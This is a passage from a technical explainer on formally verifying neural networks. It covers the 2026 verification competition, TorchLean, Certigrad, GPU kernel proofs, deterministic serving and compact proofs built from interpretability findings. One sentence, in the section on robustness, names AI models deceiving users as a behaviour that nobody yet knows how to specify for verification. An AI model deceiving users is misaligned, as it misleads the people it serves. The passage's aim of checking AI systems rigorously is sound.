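When a network has few inputs, splitting the inputs can work better than splitting the neurons. PyRAT, a French verifier that came third in 2026, splits inputs on small problems. In the two-neuron example, cutting the square of inputs into three pieces is enough: one where *x*₁ is negative, and two where it is positive, divided by the sign of *x*₂. Recomputing the linear bound on each piece gives at most 2.5. For an image, however, halving each of the 3,072 input ranges once would produce 2^3072 pieces.

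SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, gives some idea of how much the splitting contributes, because it never splits. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds with optimised slopes. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On CIFAR-100, a set of image queries, it found all 33 known counterexamples but proved none of the 127 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. The CIFAR-100 comparison is a little unfair, because the benchmark's designers had left out queries that the basic linear method could prove.

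### The rules and results for 2026

The 2026 results cover 13 tools and 3,618 queries in 30 benchmarks. The organisers ran every tool on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, with time limits of about 20 seconds to an hour per query. Each tool's developers could choose its settings for each benchmark.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none for giving up, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then received a score of 100, and the others received proportional scores. If two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. This rule is sensible, but a false proof went unpenalized if no other tool found a counterexample.

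In the main track, which had 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points. A newcomer called vibecheck scored 2,279, PyRAT 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the main track's 3,373 queries. That percentage makes the field look somewhat stronger than it is, because nearly a third of the queries came from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks are very small.

A query also counts as solved when the tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property. Of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 answers in the main track, 1,182 were counterexamples. On one set of image classifiers, it solved 152 of 180 queries, and the network was not robust in 127 of those 152.

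The table compares selected results with those reported a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The percentages count both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
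| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| ml4acopf, power grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 91.3% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 95.6% | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 55.5% |

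The clearest gain is on CIFAR-100, where a rise of 15 points over 200 queries is unlikely to be luck. Results on TinyImageNet and the vision transformers hardly changed. The drop on traffic signs may not mean much, because there were only 45 queries and the rules for accepting counterexamples had changed. No tool proved a traffic-sign property in either year, so every answer was a counterexample. The two years' queries also differ in how many have counterexamples, so small changes in the table are best ignored. Total scores cannot measure progress, because they are relative to each year's best tool.

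Verification has become much faster since researchers introduced the ACAS Xu properties. Proofs then took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

The table omits the result of a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, managed 123 (61.5%). ACT's result might be a breakthrough, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had removed queries for which they could find counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. Until somebody confirms ACT's proofs independently, α,β-CROWN's figure is the safer one.

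### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about that network in 2026. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the same verifier could not solve more than a third of their queries.

The set of inputs is part of the explanation. Some of the VGGNet16 queries change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 colour values. A small change to one pixel does not switch most neurons between active and inactive, so the network is almost linear over those inputs and needs little splitting. Networks in another benchmark have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every query about them. By contrast, PyRAT solved only 10% of the queries about a 275-parameter flight-control network, although α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved them all.

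Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. A tool called Relusplitter exploits this to produce harder benchmarks. Suppose a neuron's value *z* always lies between 1 and 2, so that it is always active. One can replace it with

1.5 + ReLU(*z* − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − *z*),

which still equals *z* but contains two neurons that could each be active or inactive. Nothing about the network's behaviour has changed, but a verifier now has more cases to consider.

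The type of calculation also matters. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Splitting a ReLU once makes it exactly linear on each side, but a product such as *ab* never becomes linear, however often one splits the ranges of *a* and *b*. If both run from −1 to 1, the best linear upper bounds can be too high by 1, and halving both ranges reduces that error to ¼. Attention also includes softmax, a curved function that splitting never makes exactly linear either.

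The competition's transformers are deliberately simple so that verifiers have a chance of proving properties about them. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced standard layer normalisation with a component that is easier to verify. They label only about 60% of images correctly.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the small models that researchers trained on seL4 proofs, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and roughly 100,000 times as many as these transformers. Some open models have around a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The comparison with VGGNet16 greatly understates the gap because VGGNet16 has no attention. Neither comparison accounts for how language models produce text. An image classifier answers in one pass, whereas a language model produces a long reply piece by piece, and each piece becomes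 part of the input for the next. A verifier would have to carry its bounds through all those steps, and they would tend to become looser at each one.

### A verifier written by Claude Code

The runner-up, vibecheck, came from Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University, who had Claude Code write it over two months, mostly with Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including optimised slopes like those in α,β-CROWN, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". It finished ahead of several tools that research groups have developed over years, and it received no penalties, while α,β-CROWN received one.

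Bak has published on neural-network verification for years and is one of the competition's organisers. He also leads the team behind an older verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh and solved 1,378 queries in the main track, compared with vibecheck's 3,108. So it seems that an expert with a coding agent can now build, in two months, a tool that rivals the best. Ladner and colleagues do not report how much time the expert spent during those months or what the model's use cost.

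Unlike the Rust code in SymCrypt, vibecheck has no proof of correctness. No errors were found in scoring its results on thousands of queries, which is good test evidence, but a false proof could have gone undetected.

Some of the competition's benchmarks are intended to expose false proofs. SoundnessBench, for example, contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it. Penalties do not always indicate false proofs, however. Agate, the most heavily penalised tool, lost most of its points because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out.

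A better remedy is to demand evidence for every proof, as Philipp did with Z3. For the two-neuron example, the evidence would list the three cases and give multipliers for the inequalities in each. When both neurons are active, *y* = 2*x*₁, and doubling *x*₁ ≤ 1 gives *y* ≤ 2, which contradicts the assumption that *y* exceeds 2.5. A checker only needs to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built an independent checker for proofs from Marabou, another neural-network verifier. VNN-COMP's organisers say that requiring such proofs from every entrant is a longer-term goal.

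### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Under the exact scoring, the tool NNV received credit for 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 queries and α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have received credit for opposite answers on at least 19 queries. With the tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties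 on that benchmark.

For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples and required the input to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that reported a proof. This avoids unfair penalties but does not settle which tool is right. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, so at least one query again earned points for both a proof and a counterexample.

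Rounding matters more when the proved bound is close to the true maximum. In the two-neuron example, the true maximum is 2, so rounding could not plausibly invalidate a proof that *y* ≤ 2.5, but it could invalidate a proof that *y* ≤ 2. PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, though the deployed program's exact rounding still depends on its code.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues for directly verifying the code that implements a neural network. To encourage this, it supplies 912 test problems in plain C, with networks of at most 170,000 parameters. Another gap arises if the file that the verifier reads does not match the model that a company deploys. The TorchLean project tries to remove this mismatch by building, running and verifying networks in one environment.

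### Robust near one input is not safe everywhere

A proof of local robustness covers one photograph and its near neighbours, but not other photographs, even of the same object from another angle. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, since a network may label a cat as a dog just as robustly. The variations covered can be very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns cameras on indoor robots, some queries allow the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

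Larger input sets are harder to verify, and networks trained to make verification easier lose accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers in this way for a new 2026 benchmark. For changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of test images were both correctly labelled and robust. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labelled only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness as well for 35.5%.

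A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on a smaller share of the images, 60.3%. The wider network was not necessarily less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of the images, even with about 17 minutes for each. The verifier's speed seems to partly limit what can be proved here.

Verification can cover more realistic changes by using another network to generate them. In the "distribution shift" benchmark, a generator slants handwritten digits by varying amounts, and for each query a tool must determine whether a classifier still reads them correctly. Six tools solved all 72 queries. These results are more relevant to ordinary use than results for small changes to separate pixels, but they hold only for the slanted digits that the generator can produce.

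The cersyve benchmark concerns small control systems with two to six state variables. Each network marks out a region of states as safe, and the verifier must check that no state in this region breaks a safety limit and that the system never leaves the region once inside it. Such a region is close to the set of recoverable states that a simplex monitor needs. Three verifiers settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples to six. The proofs apply to every state in the range, but they depend on a model of how the system moves, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

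Choosing the input set is even harder for language. The safeNLP benchmark includes sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into vectors, and took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing those vectors. The verifier must determine whether a small classifier recognises every point in the box as the same kind of question. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

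A counterexample may be harmless, because the box contains points that no sentence produces. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the vectors, which is far larger than the classifier.

Nobody knows how to write a query for the behaviour that people worry about most in advanced AI, such as deceiving users. The query would have to describe mathematically the situations in which a model might deceive and the replies that count as deception, and a faster verifier would not supply either description. Some researchers are working on a different improvement, proofs that use knowledge of how a network works internally, but so far only for very small transformers and simple tasks.

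## TorchLean: one environment for building, running and proving networks

Engineers usually train a network with a library such as PyTorch and export it to a standard file format such as ONNX. A verifier reads the file and builds its own model of the network, while the deployed network runs on GPU kernels that the verifier does not check. The trained network, the exported file, the verifier's model and the deployed network may compute slightly different functions, and the proof covers only the verifier's model.

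In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap by doing everything in Lean. They point out that some exporters record only the operations a program performs on one sample input, so the exported file omits any branch the program did not take on that input.

### A valid proof about the wrong network

Suppose a network averages up to four sensor readings, each between 0 and 3, and must never output more than 2 when only two readings arrive. The program fills the two empty places with zeros, known as padding, and uses a mask to leave them out of the average. If the exporter loses the mask, the two versions compute

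- trained network: (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2
- exported network: (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0 + 0)/4

A verifier that reads the exported file can prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The proof is valid for that file, but the trained network outputs 3 when both readings are 3. Nothing crashes, and both versions give the same answer on a test with four readings.

Rounding can cause a similar failure. Many training programs compute log(*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*). With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0, the answer is almost exactly 100. But *e*^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43, and a 32-bit float cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10^38, so a program that follows the formula literally returns infinity. Careful programmers avoid this by subtracting the larger of *a* and *b* from both exponents first and adding it back at the end. In exact real arithmetic, both versions give the same answer, so a proof about one that ignores rounding also applies to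 the other.

### Shapes as types

A model in TorchLean looks much as it would in PyTorch. This one comes from the project's documentation, LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*:

```
def model :=
  nn.Sequential![
    nn.linear 2 8,
    nn.op .relu,
    nn.linear 8 1
  ]
```

The first layer turns two numbers into eight, and the last turns eight into one. The shape of a tensor is part of its type, so if someone changes the last layer to `nn.linear 4 1`, Lean rejects the definition before anything runs.

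PyTorch would also report that mistake, but only when the program runs. It may miss others because it automatically stretches small arrays to fit larger ones. If a program should add three numbers to a 3 × 3 table, one per column, but adds one per row instead, the result has the right shape but the wrong values. TorchLean makes the programmer state how to stretch the array. Type checking cannot catch the lost mask, however, because both averages turn the same number of inputs into one output.

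### One graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean therefore also avoids exporting a separate copy of the model. It translates the model into a graph of operations and uses it to run the network, compute gradients and propagate bounds. Each node records an operation, the shape of its output and the earlier nodes that supply its inputs. Evaluating the nodes in order computes the network's output, and proofs about the network can use induction over the same list. The definition of the attention operation includes the mask.

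The same graph can be evaluated with different kinds of numbers. One example is a linear layer with two inputs and one output, *y* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1.

| Kind of number | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floats, adding the 1 last | 0.1 and 0.1, rounded | about 1.10000002 |
| 32-bit floats, adding the 1 first | 0.1 and 0.1, rounded | about 1.09999990 |
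| Intervals | both from 0 to 0.2 | from 0.6 to 1.6 |

No 32-bit float equals 0.1 exactly, and the order of addition affects the rounding, as in the verification competition. With intervals, the lowest output comes from the lowest *x*₁ and the highest *x*₂, because *x*₂ has a negative weight. That output is 3 × 0 − 2 × 0.2 + 1 = 0.6. TorchLean can also carry linear expressions through the graph, as CROWN does.

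Theorems connect these versions. For basic arithmetic, George and colleagues prove that each operation in their model of 32-bit floats gives the real-number result, rounded, as long as nothing overflows. They also prove that their float intervals, whose ends they round outwards, contain the real-number result. They assume, rather than prove, that a particular chip and compiler behave like the model.

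The shared graph helps most when people write the model in Lean. Even then, the proof that translating a program into the graph preserves its meaning covers only a simple class of programs. TorchLean can also capture a graph from PyTorch, but according to LeanDojo, TorchLean's checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. If the capture lost the mask in the sensor example, TorchLean would receive a well-formed graph of the wrong network.

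### A theorem about gradients

Training needs the gradient of the loss, which indicates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by going through the graph in reverse. If the loss is *v* + *v*², then *v* feeds two operations, which contribute 1 and 2*v* to the gradient, and the algorithm has to add them. A program that kept only one contribution might still train a network, but poorly, and its developers might mistake the bug for a problem with the data.

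George and colleagues prove that for a graph *G*, an input *x* and a list of weights *s* on the outputs, backpropagation returns

*DG*(*x*)ᵀ *s*,

where *DG*(*x*) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs. With a single output and *s* = 1, this is the ordinary gradient. The theorem is about exact real numbers, and it requires a correct derivative rule for every operation in the graph. Some rules hold only under further conditions: the input to a ReLU must not be 0, the input to a logarithm must be positive, and a maximum must not have ties.

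The paper supplies proved rules for operations including linear layers, convolutions, softmax and unmasked attention, but it does not cover complete GPT-style models or the masked blocks they are built from. By November 2026 the library had a proved rule for each of the 166 inputs to its standard operators. LeanDojo also reports that the software rejects a certificate that states only that a rule equals itself.

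### Certigrad's proof in 2017

An earlier system, Certigrad, already had a proof of this kind. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built it in an early version of Lean for networks that draw random numbers as they run. Such a network's gradient varies from run to run, so they proved that it is right on average:

E[sampled gradient] = ∇E[loss].

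They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + *e*^*x*). A programmer mistakenly gives its derivative as 1/(1 + *e*^*x*) and tries to prove this correct. Lean simplifies the claim until the programmer has to show that

1/(1 + *e*^*x*) = *e*^*x*/(1 + *e*^*x*),

which is false unless *x* is 0. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also supplies the repair. The proof of Certigrad itself exposed two errors in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

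The theorem applies if the graph is well formed, the necessary gradients and integrals exist, and their order can be swapped. A further procedure proved these conditions for one model. Selsam and colleagues assumed the background mathematics as axioms, and at first left out some conditions to save work, which made the axioms unsound. They illustrate the danger with the axiom *x*/*x* = 1, which gives 0 = 0 × (0/0) = 0/0 = 1 if *x* is allowed to be 0. They later repaired their axioms and carried the missing conditions through the whole proof. TorchLean can take its calculus from Mathlib, Lean's library of proved mathematics.

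Selsam and colleagues say the method increased the workload "substantially" but give no figure. In hindsight, they had found every bug before they proved most of the lemmas. Proving the rest gave them certainty but led to no further corrections, so it may be worth stopping early when certainty is not essential. On a model of handwritten digits, Certigrad took 7% longer than TensorFlow for each pass through the data. To run it, they replaced real numbers with floats and used an unverified library for the matrix arithmetic, neither of which the theorem covers.

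### Checking an outside verifier's bounds

TorchLean's own bound propagation is much weaker than α,β-CROWN's, so TorchLean can also check bounds found by another program. The checker recomputes each node's bounds from those of its inputs. For the linear layer above, it would accept the claim that *y* lies between 0.5 and 1.7, which is looser than necessary, but reject the claim that *y* lies between 0.7 and 1.6.

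For linear bounds, α,β-CROWN also supplies the slopes it used and lists the neurons it treats as always active or always inactive. The checker confirms that the interval for each listed neuron lies above zero if the neuron is treated as active and below zero if it is treated as inactive, and it recomputes the bounding lines.

This does not always produce a Lean proof. In the tests on competition problems, the checker used the computer's 64-bit floats, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about. LeanDojo distinguishes a program that reports "accepted" from a theorem, which also needs a proof that the checker is sound and kernel-checked evidence of acceptance. The paper's description of the competition results as "Lean-verified" is therefore a little generous.

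### What the experiments proved

George and colleagues tried 30 queries about networks that classify handwritten digits, in the format of the verification competition.

| Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TorchLean, intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.1 s |
| TorchLean, linear bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.6 s |
| TorchLean, linear bounds with imported slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.2 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 of 30 | 8.4 s |
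| α-CROWN outside Lean, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.7 s |

The last two rows would count as TorchLean results only if TorchLean's checker had replayed the bounds, and George and colleagues don't report that it did.

Results were better for a classifier with one linear layer that maps 64 inputs to 10 scores. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each input, taking 0.03 milliseconds per image. But this network has only 650 parameters and no ReLU neurons, so the checker doesn't have to split cases.

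A third experiment involved searching for states in which a neural controller with 100-neuron layers might violate a stability condition. A short search took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds, or about 80,000 times as long, in TorchLean, which was simulating 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit. For this controller, the paper reports an upper bound on the loss over a small set of inputs, not a finished proof of stability.

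People can use TorchLean to define and train GPT-style models, image generators and reinforcement-learning programs, and to state precisely what each should compute. But the proofs about trained networks so far cover only small ones, none of which is a language model.

FlashAttention illustrates the difference. This widely used method computes attention in blocks to avoid moving large tables in and out of a GPU's memory. The TorchLean paper proves that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention, but it defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention with block-size settings that the definition ignores. Lean accepts the theorem because both sides are the same by definition, so the proof cannot reveal a mistake in the block-by-block calculation. More recent work in the library does analyse that calculation, and bounds the rounding error in FlashAttention's version of softmax.

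### Proofs about GPU kernels

In the paper, TorchLean's kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, are all unverified. They include matrix multiplication, convolution, pooling, softmax, normalisation, Fourier transforms and FlashAttention. The library now uses LibTorch, the C++ version of PyTorch, for most of these operations, and also lists it as trusted.

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, November 2026) showed that one can verify such kernels. Most tools translate programs for NVIDIA's GPUs into PTX, a low-level language. PTX programs are hard to reason about because thousands of threads share memory. If one thread writes 1 to a cell that held 0 and another thread reads the cell, the second thread may get either number unless both threads wait at a barrier between the write and the read.

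The proofs first allow every read to return any value. They then exclude the runs that break NVIDIA's memory rules and show that every remaining run that finishes produces the right output. This would hold even for an incorrect kernel if a mistake in the rules excluded every run, so Koska and colleagues also prove that at least one run remains.

The seven verified examples are small, with 454 instructions in total. They include matrix multiplication and a layer that sends each input to one of two "expert" networks. The proofs take 34,034 lines, half of them for one 98-instruction matrix multiplication that uses the special hardware of recent chips. That is 75 lines per instruction, compared with 23 per line of C for seL4. Language models helped write the proofs, so their length matters less than it once would have.

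Koska and colleagues' FlashAttention theorem, unlike TorchLean's, is about a program, but the program is a plain version with one thread for each output number, not the fast kernel that companies use. The researchers wrote all the kernels by hand because compiler output is harder to verify. They also treat floats as real numbers, so their method would not detect the overflow in log(*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*). The theorems assume that NVIDIA's assembler and hardware are correct and that the kernels never do anything the PTX rules leave undefined.

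Other projects start from CUDA code written by language models. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) translates a subset of CUDA into Lean to prove what a kernel computes, and uses a separate verifier, VerCors, to rule out memory errors and interference between threads. *ProofWright* (2025) combines VerCors with Rocq for kernels that process each array element separately.

### One model, several outputs

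Even with correct kernels, a server may run the same network in different ways. It processes several users' requests together, splits long prompts into chunks and reuses stored results from earlier requests. These choices can change the order of additions, and therefore the last digits of the output, as in the linear layer above.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often this happens. They compared the scores a language model uses to pick its next piece of text, and counted a match only if every bit agreed. With Llama3.1-8B on the popular server vLLM, changing which requests ran together left the scores identical in 177 of 296 comparisons. A special mode of vLLM raised this to all 296. With another model, Gemma3-4B, the scores in the same mode matched in at most 242 of 296 comparisons, and in none of 90 when the server split the prompt differently. A mismatch is not necessarily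 a bug, but a theorem about "the network" assumes that the network computes a single function.

Vosti is a server with a proof that these choices never change the scores. In the first part of the proof, Verus checks the scheduling and the store of earlier results, using the invariant that every stored value equals what the model would compute afresh. In the second part, another tool uses Z3 to show that each GPU kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is running. Qin and colleagues assume, without proof, that the kernel compiler and the translation connecting the two parts are correct. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

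Vosti sacrifices some speed. It generated text more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and its competitor SGLang, but 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's special mode.

The proof works for a model with 8 billion parameters because it does not depend on what the parameters do. For the same reason, it does not show that the scores are right. A server that gave every next word a score of zero would satisfy the specification. To connect Vosti to a graph like TorchLean's, someone would have to prove that each kernel computes the corresponding operation in the graph, in the 16-bit arithmetic that Qin and colleagues used for their comparisons with vLLM.

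## Proofs about small transformers that use knowledge of how they work

Trained networks may have structure that a proof could use, even though they rarely divide into independent parts that a verifier could handle one at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this structure by working out from a network's parameters which algorithm it carries out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such findings in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to write compact proofs, which take far fewer steps than running the network on every input.

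### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, the share of all inputs it answers correctly. Unlike a proof of local robustness, it covers every input, but it allows some mistakes. The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program, given the parameters of any network of this design, never returns a number above that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one particular network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

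The simplest such program tries every input. It computes the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2^47 operations (140 trillion). Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For lists of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3.

### Treating many inputs together

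The trained networks all work similarly. The attention circuit gives each number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size. The output circuit then adds to each number's score as a possible answer, in proportion to its weight. With the input 5, 20, 31, 17, the 31 gets about 800,000 times the weight of the 20, so the network outputs 31. Near-ties are harder because the weights are closer together. With the input 31, 30, 30, 30, the 31 gets only about 53% of the total weight.

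Because the head computes a weighted average, a proof can skip most inputs. Take the input 31, 20, 5, 12 and some wrong answer. The network avoids that answer if its lead over 31 is negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 31 and the 12 together have weight 10 and contribute −50 to the lead, the 20 has weight 2 and contributes 8, and the 5 has weight 1 and contributes 1. Dividing the contributions by the weights gives the lead:

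| Input | Lead of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 31, 20, 20, 12 | (−50 + 16)/(10 + 4) = −2.4 |
| 31, 5, 5, 12 | (−50 + 2)/(10 + 2) = −4.0 |
| 31, 20, 5, 12 | (−50 + 9)/(10 + 3) = −3.2 |

The numerator and denominator in the last row are the averages of those in the two rows above, so the mixed input's lead lies between the other two. If the network is right on both inputs with a repeated number, it is also right on the mixed one. This simple version ignores the order of the numbers. The actual proof assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the result only slightly because the networks hardly use position.

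The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose these, with a few cases each. The program also computes the products of the network's matrices once and reuses them, so the proof takes about 2^25 operations (34 million). Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

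Still shorter proofs rely more heavily on what the network has learned. The network gives very little weight to numbers well below the largest, so a proof can treat them all at once and assume the worst case. This removes one of the three choices, but the worst cases it combines may never occur together. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two terms that depend on the largest number. For some values the terms are 0 and 0, and for others 10 and −10. The sum is always 0, but adding the minimum of each term gives −10. Moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minimums avoids most of this underestimate. On the real networks, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

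### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter kind of proof. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic proof | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Small numbers grouped, with the averaging trick | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
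| Small numbers grouped, without the trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Grouped, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

The last column estimates how many values a proof must look up in the network because the explanation does not supply them. Shorter proofs look up fewer values, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that compact proofs require understanding. Part of this correlation is built in, since looking up values also makes a proof longer.

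Comparing networks under the same strategy gives better evidence. According to the explanation, attention depends on a single pattern, the size of each number. In the average network, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. In networks where this ratio was higher, the explanation fitted better, and the proofs tended to guarantee more without being longer. For one group of strategies, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

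A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of a given length. Relying on the explanation for more of the proof usually loosens the bound, because the network never follows the explanation exactly.

The cubic proof also works for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, it guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and ran in under two minutes. A few thousand random tests would estimate average accuracy more closely, but the proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network is always right, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. These guarantees assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding to later work.

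### Why small errors add up

The attention circuit is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid multiplying them out by describing each matrix as its main pattern plus a small remainder, then bounding the effect of the remainders. Their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Each multiplication adds up 32 products. If every product is 1 or −1 at random, the size of the sum is typically about 5.7, but a proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for a sum as large as 32. By this rough estimate, three multiplications in a row make the allowance about 180 times too large. Multiplying out the matrices would show that most of the errors cancel, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that work.

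Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they cancel. If so, better interpretability tools would not help with this part of the proof. The problem would be worse in deeper networks, because each layer adds its own errors and can amplify those from earlier layers.

### Testing an explanation by trying to prove it

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that, unlike the networks above, has ReLU neurons. It has 512 of them and adds two numbers modulo 59. They found that the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. For the network's four main frequencies, the approximation is off by 3% to 5%, but the error bound they could prove without trying every input was 48% to 70%. They calculated this bound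 as if the curve always moved away from each rectangle as steeply as possible. Like the earlier proofs, theirs also lacked an explanation of how errors cancel, so it did not offset overestimates in one place against underestimates in another.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. For their proof, they build an idealised network that exactly follows their explanation of how the real network works. The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it on one pair shows how it performs on all the others. They then bound how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised network's. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the difference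 can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network also gives the right answer.

The program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and almost nothing for about half. Many of the networks it failed on did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons that the explanation required.

Proofs based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. Proponents of that explanation had supported it with experiments in which they altered parts of a network and observed the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and got similar results. Trying to write a proof was therefore the stricter test. But as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the people who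 wrote the proof may have used estimates that were too loose.

### Larger models and automatic proofs

In all three studies, people had to work out the explanation and write the general argument by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), to which Gross contributed, outlines a way to automate this for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model with a single list of features. If a crosscoder describes the model well, the same procedure can turn its description into a proof, whatever the model's task.

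The procedure follows the error in the description from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error,

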